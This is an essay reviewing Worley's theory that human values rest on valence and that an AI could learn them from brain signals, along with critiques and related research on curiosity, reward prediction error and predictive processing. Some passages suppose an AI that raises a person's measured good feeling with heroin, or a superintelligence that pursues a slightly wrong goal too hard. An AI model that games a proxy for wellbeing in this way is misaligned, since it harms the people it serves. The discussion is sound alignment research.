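Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) have since tested whether people are drawn to what they are getting better at. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, 382 people played an online game with four families of monsters. In each round the player picked a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked, and learned the answer. In the easiest family, the monsters varied in only one feature, which determined the food they liked. In the hardest learnable family, a combination of two features determined the food. In the fourth family the food was random, so players couldn't learn to predict it.

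After 15 practice rounds with each family, players had 250 rounds to choose freely among them. The researchers told 196 players to learn as much as possible for a test and the other 186 to do as they liked. If low error is what feels good, the second group should have settled on the easiest family. They spent 33% of their rounds there, more than the 25% an even split would give, but they spent the rest on harder ones. Of this group, 52 mastered all three learnable families, compared with 88 in the group expecting a test. The group expecting a test spent 37% of its rounds on the random family, perhaps because its members were trying to learn everything and were doing worst there.

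Ten and colleagues then compared mathematical models of the players' choices. The best-fitting models included both a player's score and learning progress, meaning the recent change in that score. However, people can choose an activity without enjoying it.

Other studies have found similar results. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues let people explore several environments containing noisy but learnable sequences, and found that they tended to stay where they were making more progress. In a later experiment, 102 four-year-olds guessed where characters were hiding in a touchscreen game. *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the children preferred characters that were newer to them and offered more progress.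 Novelty independently influenced exploration in both experiments, which a theory based only on falling error would have to explain.

The exact formula is still in dispute. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue from machine learning that an explorer should use the absolute value of its progress, which counts getting worse as well as getting better. People would then be as curious about a game they are rapidly getting worse at as about one they are improving at equally fast. On Van de Cruys's theory, only the improvement feels good. If both are right, curiosity and good feeling depend on different quantities. Chartouny and colleagues say new experiments are needed to separate the competing interpretations.

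### Errors that can be good news

*Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) proposes that agents choose their goals and actions to maximize expected reward prediction error, whereas Worley's theory is about minimizing prediction error. Reward prediction error is a different kind of error, positive when things go better than expected and negative when they go worse. If a person who expects nothing in the post gets a cheque for £50, the reward prediction error is +50, and if they get a fine for £50 it is −50. A system that only predicted the contents of envelopes might register the same error for both.

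At each step the error is

*δ* = *R* + *γV̂*(*s*′) − *V̂*(*s*)

where *R* is the reward received, *V̂*(*s*) is the agent's estimate of the future reward available from its old state, and *V̂*(*s*′) is its estimate from the new one. The number *γ*, which is less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the estimates stay fixed while the agent adds up these errors, with later errors also counting for less, the intermediate terms cancel. The expected total is *V* − *V̂*, the true value of a course of action minus the agent's estimate of it.

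Suppose a walker thinks a hill is worth 5 and it is really worth 8. The expected error is 3, so the hill attracts her. After enough climbs her estimate reaches 8, the expected error is zero, and she looks for another hill. Gershman allows that people may keep valuing good things they fully expect, and offers a version that combines the two motives. He also says that the proposal is not yet a practical algorithm and that it is an open question whether it is adequate as a theory of human goals.

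The evidence about mood fits this fairly well. Gershman cites a gambling experiment by Robb Rutledge and colleagues (2014) in which recent reward prediction errors strongly predicted how people rated their well-being from moment to moment. He also cites studies in which people preferred a rising series of payments to other series, even when it paid less in total.

None of this refutes Worley outright, because he can describe the cheque as bringing someone closer to a set point for money and the fine as taking them further away. But then the good feeling comes from approaching the set point rather than being near it. Gershman notes that before an agent reaches its goal, reward prediction error is roughly the rate at which its estimated value is rising, which is similar to Van de Cruys's falling error. The wording of the 2019 theory, in which a system signals "good" when error is at its minimum,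 fits these findings poorly. A better wording would be that people feel good when they approach their set points faster than they expected.

### Valence in every experience

Worley cites evidence from meditation that every experience carries some valence. This evidence doesn't depend on whether valence tracks the level of prediction error or its rate of change. If each control system signals how far its input is from a set point, each experience would include an evaluation.

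Demski basically agreed with the description of experience and thought it was some evidence for a hierarchy of thermostats, but not for one that minimizes prediction error.

Demski also doubted that meditation could show where in the brain the verdicts come from. Suppose a meditator hears a dripping tap and notices a faint displeasure. A low-level system for sound may have sent a negative signal along with the drip. Or a much higher system may have received the sound, classified it as unpleasant, and added the displeasure then. The meditator would report the same thing either way. Demski argued that people can report only what reaches the top of the hierarchy, which is a summary of what happens below. A controller low in the hierarchy may have a goal and a measure of how well it is doing, but that doesn't mean anyone can feel or describe that measure.

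Demski himself mentioned that people can sometimes attend to low-level features, such as the individual lines in a drawing. But he thought a simple hierarchy didn't predict this, so the theory would need to explain how such attention works before it could rely on introspection. Worley agreed that this was a good point and hoped others would check it with better brain imaging.

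## Whether brain signals could tell an AI what people value

Even if scanners could show every positive and negative signal in a person's brain, an AI system could learn the person's values from those signals only if values arise from valence, which is Worley's third premise. His fourth premise is that reading values this way would be safer than inferring them from behaviour. He argued for it largely by criticizing inference from behaviour.

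### Worley's case against behaviour

The alternative he had in mind was the work of Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher who was trying to improve on the idea of human values behind inverse reinforcement learning. In that method, a system watches someone act and infers the reward they seem to be pursuing. Worley called this behaviourist because the person's values are a hidden variable and the observer sees only their behaviour. He granted that such approaches had been extremely useful in many fields for about a century.

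Suppose a man is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Its expected benefit to him is the probability he gives to rain multiplied by how much he minds getting wet. That benefit is 1 if he puts the probability at 0.5 and his dislike of getting wet is 2, and it is also 1 if he puts the probability at 0.25 and his dislike is 4. He makes the same choice in both cases, so the choice can't show whether he thinks rain is more likely or minds getting wet more.

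Sennesh and Ramstead argue that behaviour depends on both beliefs and values, so nobody can infer a person's values from it without separately knowing how that person forms beliefs. They cite a result by Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that Occam's razor (the preference for simpler explanations) is not enough to infer the preferences of an irrational agent. So Armstrong and Worley agreed that normative assumptions are needed. Worley objected that inferring values from behaviour requires large ones, because the chain of inference from actions to values is so long.

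He claimed five advantages for starting from the brain instead:

- It is simple.
- It needs little inference. If the theory is completely right, the only room for error is in measuring neurons.
- It captures a person's internal state as directly as possible.
- It works for irrational people as well as rational ones.
- It can survive some mistakes, because the general picture of the brain as a Bayesian reasoner is probably right enough even if the control-system model is wrong.

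The point about irrational people seems the strongest. A brain scan might show that the person who buys chocolate every evening feels bad about it at the till, which receipts wouldn't show. The claim about inference is weaker than it looks, because the theory isn't completely right. Worley gave up the idea that every set point is a prediction, and people's feelings seem to follow the rate at which error falls more closely than its level. An AI would therefore interpret the same scan differently depending on which theory its designers had given it.

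### Heroin and the outside world

A commenter on the 2019 post raised what is probably the most serious objection to the plan. People want things to happen in the world, such as a daughter getting well, and don't usually want a brain state for its own sake. An AI that aimed at the brain state could produce it with heroin. To prevent this, the designers would have to teach the AI the normal circumstances for applying its rating, so that it discounts a good feeling caused by heroin but not one caused by the daughter's recovery. The commenter expected this to require a lot of judgement about values, perhaps drawn from human behaviour, which would "de-purify" an account that was attractive because it didn't need any.

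Worley's own argument about Goodhart effects applies here too. A valence signal measures how well things are going for someone, but heroin can raise the signal without making things go better. Measuring brain signals instead of what people buy requires less inference about their values, but it also brings the AI closer to a signal it could manipulate directly.

The commenter also worried, with less confidence, about people's views on ethics itself, including what one ought to want, how to make decisions, and what makes someone the same person over time. A system that learns from behaviour picks up these views the same way it picks up a liking for pasta. If the liking for pasta comes straight from brain structure and the ethical views have to come from somewhere else, the two will have very different bases and might conflict.

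Worley agreed that there is a "dangerous, bad reduction" of values to valence that leaves out much of what people care about. But he thought the rest is valence too. He argued that human brains must compute every concern the commenter had mentioned, so an account based on what brains do can't leave anything out, although recovering it all might take a great deal of computation.

This is true, but it shows only that the information is there. A bank's computers store every customer's balance as electrical charges, but an engineer who measured all the charges perfectly would still need to know the file format to read the balances. The commenter was similarly asking for a way to tell what in the outside world a given brain state is about. They also asked how anyone would put the result into an AI that plans and searches far better than people and doesn't minimize prediction error the way people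 do. Worley admitted that he had no method for this yet. He wanted the theory first because, without it, the only way to check a method would be to build the AI and watch what it did, and by then it might be too late.

### When the prediction is failure

Reading brains would have a clear advantage if brains kept beliefs and values apart. A scan might then show that the man with the umbrella thinks rain is unlikely but hates getting wet. Jan Kulveit had already argued, in *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (2018), that the two are almost impossible to separate. His best guess was that motivations are often error signals from subsystems, such as those that track hunger or social status. He later told Worley that the 2019 theory sounded close to a restatement of this view, with some unhelpful simplifications.

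Kulveit asks what happens when someone's model of the world strongly predicts failure and suffering. Such a person may bring the failure about, because this minimizes prediction error. A student who is certain he will fail an exam might stop revising, and then fail as expected. If "good" means low prediction error, an AI that read his brain would conclude that he valued failing and might help him fail.

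Worley could reply that the student's set points fit his past rather than his present, which is how he explained some mental illness. That seems right about the student, but the AI would still need a way to tell outdated set points from sound ones. It couldn't do this from the error signal alone, because both kinds produce errors in the same way. The designers would have to supply the standard, which is a normative assumption of the kind Worley hoped to minimize.

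A commenter on Kulveit's post thought that predictive processing added nothing new, since standard decision theory already allows changes in probabilities to be offset by changes in utilities without altering a person's preferences. This is correct for behaviour, as the umbrella example shows. But if Kulveit is right, the same ambiguity exists inside the brain, so a scanner won't remove it.

### From prediction error to valence

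In December 2019, two months after the original post, Worley shifted the emphasis of his view from predictive coding to valence. He wrote in *Values, Valence, and Alignment* that his central claim was that human values are rooted in valence, and that predictive coding had helped him reach it. He had come to believe that valence was a natural category only by thinking of it as the signal in predictive coding, but he allowed that other evidence might convince other people.

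Worley argued that the brain computes values from valence, a view he called the "constructive" account, and contrasted it with two others that Peter Carruthers discussed. Carruthers defended a representational account, in which valence represents things as good or bad without requiring any concept of goodness. He compared this to an animal that has no concept of thirty but sees about thirty dots on a screen and can tell them from forty, though not from thirty-five. In the competing hedonic account, valence is itself value. Worley thought the representational account had things backwards, and he rejected the hedonic account because it left the brain nothing to compute between valence and value. He only sketched an argument for the constructive account and described the rest of the work as a bet that it would prove correct.

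The two accounts have different implications for heroin. Carruthers can treat the drug's pleasure as something like an optical illusion, because it represents a goodness that isn't there. On the constructive account, there is no separate goodness for the pleasure to misrepresent, so the case against heroin has to come from other valence signals, such as the dread most people feel when they imagine being addicted. Carruthers does hold that people's valence responses to the options they imagine ultimately determine their choice. But then the same person feels very good on the drug and very bad at the thought of addiction, and somebody has to decide which feeling the AI should act on.

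In Worley's formal model, a function *U* combines the valences *v*ᵢ into one number, and each valence is the one a person has when in a state as they perceive it. Suppose a woman's brother is ill abroad. In state *x* he recovers and writes to her every month, while in state *y* he dies, someone forges the letters, and she never finds out. The two states look identical to her, so every *v*ᵢ gives the same value for both and *U*(*x*) = *U*(*y*). Yet if someone described the two states to her beforehand, she would surely prefer *x*. Worley suggested that the functions might apply to the actual state of the world instead, but her control systems would still have only the letters to go on. Using her feelings about the descriptions would separate the two states, but the model would then need a rule for when imagined valence should overrule the valence she would actually experience.

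Worley listed other limitations himself. The model ranks every possible state of the world, which no finite brain could do. It is also timeless, although a person's state changes while they are still working out what they prefer. It includes no method for finding someone's best or ideal values, and it leaves out questions of personal identity. Worley suspected that some of these were not real defects, since there may be no persistent or ideal values to find.

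Worley did borrow Armstrong's way of resolving preferences that seem contradictory, which is to include history in each state of the world. Someone might choose soup over salad on Monday and salad over soup on Tuesday, but if soup after a cold walk and soup after a hot one count as different things, the choices don't conflict. Armstrong also treats preferences as partial, covering only the situations a person has some model of. Worley objected that Armstrong's approach ends up needing a solution to the symbol grounding problem, the problem of how something in a mind comes to stand for something in the world. He preferred valence because it was in theory observable and left problems for neuroscience rather than philosophy. But the commenter who brought up heroin had asked how to connect brain states to the things they are about, which is much the same problem as symbol grounding.

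Using the model, Worley could define alignment as a relation between the person's preference function and the AI's utility function. He no longer thought the definition had to mention how the person and the AI model each other, because each function already reflects the person's or the AI's view of the world.

### Is valence the same thing as value?

The neuroscience only partly supports the third premise. Carruthers presents evidence that valence works as a common currency, but he also notes that goals and intentions belong to a separate control network and can produce behaviour without any support from feeling. He thinks valence may still be the ultimate source of those goals. Even so, a scan of someone's valence today might miss a promise they made years ago and still intend to keep.

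Beliefs can also change valence. As with placebos, people who expect something to be good may experience it as good even if they would otherwise have been indifferent to it. An AI that measured their enjoyment would partly be measuring the effect of what they had been told.

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes liking from wanting, which is closer to craving. An intervention can suppress one without affecting the other. Addiction is the obvious case in which a person might want something without liking it. The term "valence" doesn't by itself specify whether an AI should count liking or wanting.

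A commenter on the December post argued that anyone who started from valence would still have to study behaviour. Valence trains people, the commenter said, but the people who result aren't trying to maximize it. Most would refuse a button that pumped heroin into their brains, though they might want nothing else if they had been raised on a stronger version of the drug. The commenter considered the refusal a valid preference that depends on what the training has produced in a particular environment, which can only be learned by looking at what people do.

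Worley's answer was more modest than his original claim. He accepted that his approach was still concerned with behaviour in a sense, but said that watching neurons operate is very different from watching a person from outside. With a good model of the mechanism, researchers could rely on "smaller", less powerful normative assumptions and make fewer large leaps. This seems a reasonable hope, but it supports using brain evidence alongside behaviour rather than in place of it.

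### Does alignment need a theory of values?

Worley's March 2020 notes, *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1*, treat values as the inputs to whatever process makes a person's decisions, and preferences as patterns that an observer can find in the person's actions afterwards. Most theories instead treat preferences as causes of decisions. People can notice their own patterns and be influenced by them, so preferences can still affect later decisions. If valence is the input, Worley wrote, understanding values becomes a neuroscience problem.

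Charlie Steiner, who commented on the agenda, thought it plausible that the brain computes a single currency for rating most of its decisions and predictions, but he denied that this currency is human values. He thought the values people want an AI to learn exist at a higher level of description, where it makes sense to say that someone prefers one thing to another. He also thought researchers should aim for a trustworthy process for learning values rather than write down a correct structure in advance. Worley replied that the higher level matters but is not enough on its own, so alignment is "also" a neuroscience problem.

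Rohin Shah, who summarized the agenda for the *Alignment Newsletter*, doubted that anyone needed such a theory. He said that he and his friends were all confused about human values, yet his friends were more or less aligned with him, and superintelligent AI systems like them sounded broadly fine. Worley thought this worked only because friends have little power to optimize, and that a superintelligent friend would pursue a slightly wrong idea of the good so hard that the alignment would break down.

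Shah asked whether it would be bad for the world if a friend became ten times more intelligent. Worley expected that it would, because ordinary people bumble and their mistakes mostly cancel out, whereas a more capable person's mistakes have larger effects. He cited Stalin's collectivization of farms, Tokugawa Iemitsu's closing of Japan and Hugo Chávez's nationalizations as well-intentioned policies that did harm. Shah had said in advance that he would probably question such examples, either because the dictators weren't well-intentioned or because they had to use most of their power to keep it. Worley acknowledged another weakness in the examples: dictators have more power than other people but no greater ability to foresee consequences. He still didn't expect a smarter friend's foresight to fully offset the added risk.

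Shah also said that he judges his friends by his model of how people work as well as by their behaviour. For an AI, he would want to understand what its training rewards, and to question it early on, while it was still simple enough to understand. Worley said the gap between measure and target would remain large even then. He wanted to get "under" Goodhart effects by modelling the processes that generate values. Shah replied that humans are much easier to model than evolution, which generated them, and Worley agreed that modelling the generator is harder. His case therefore rested on a bet that the easier approaches would fail. Shah said, fairly, that Worley had asserted this more than argued for it in their exchange. But Worley was also arguing for the research as insurance, and some of it can be worthwhile even if the easier approaches are unlikely to fail.

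Worley did not carry the research much further. He later called the agenda semi-abandoned and said it had "reached an end" of what he could do. The remaining work needed skills he didn't have. He was pleased when other people took up similar questions.

### Later proposals

Some later writers have connected predictive processing with alignment by asking how to build an AI rather than what human values are. Ratoff (2021), in *Can the predictive processing model of the mind ameliorate the value-alignment problem?*, argues that future general AI will have a predictive processing architecture and will therefore come to share people's moral motivations. A critic replied that a system that only imitated human data would be safe but not very useful, and that if its errors measured the distance from a desired state of the world, its designers could give it any goal. Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility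 of deep alignment*, argues that real motivation depends on the physical dynamics of living things and that digital simulations of agents lack it. This claim concerns which systems can value anything, not what people value.

Steven Byrnes comes closer to Worley's question in *Valence & Normativity* (2023). He calls valence "the very substance out of which all normativity is built", but adds that understanding valence would not explain everything about desires and values.

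The nearest successor to Worley's proposal is the model by Sennesh and Ramstead, who want AI systems to represent people's feelings and the bodily facts behind them. They start from taxis, the movement of an organism towards or away from something, and suggest that brains later turned the same machinery inward to steer the body's internal condition. If *γ*(*z*) is the concentration of an attractive substance at position *z*, the signal at time *t* is roughly

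*r*(*t*) ≈ d/d*t* log *γ*(*z*(*t*))

This measures relative change, so going from 10 to 20 in a second gives the same total signal as going from 100 to 200. The signal is positive when the animal moves towards higher concentrations and negative when it moves away, and the animal's internal state determines how much each substance matters. Sennesh and Ramstead propose this as a basis for valence. They apply it to the roundworm *C. elegans*, which can link cues from different senses but doesn't learn associations over time, so its movements reflect what it senses now and not what it expects later. Earlier research suggests that some of the worm's sensory neurons do signal relative change. Sennesh and Ramstead ran no new experiment and leave testing the model to future work. A version for humans would also need to include learning over time and people's understanding of other minds.
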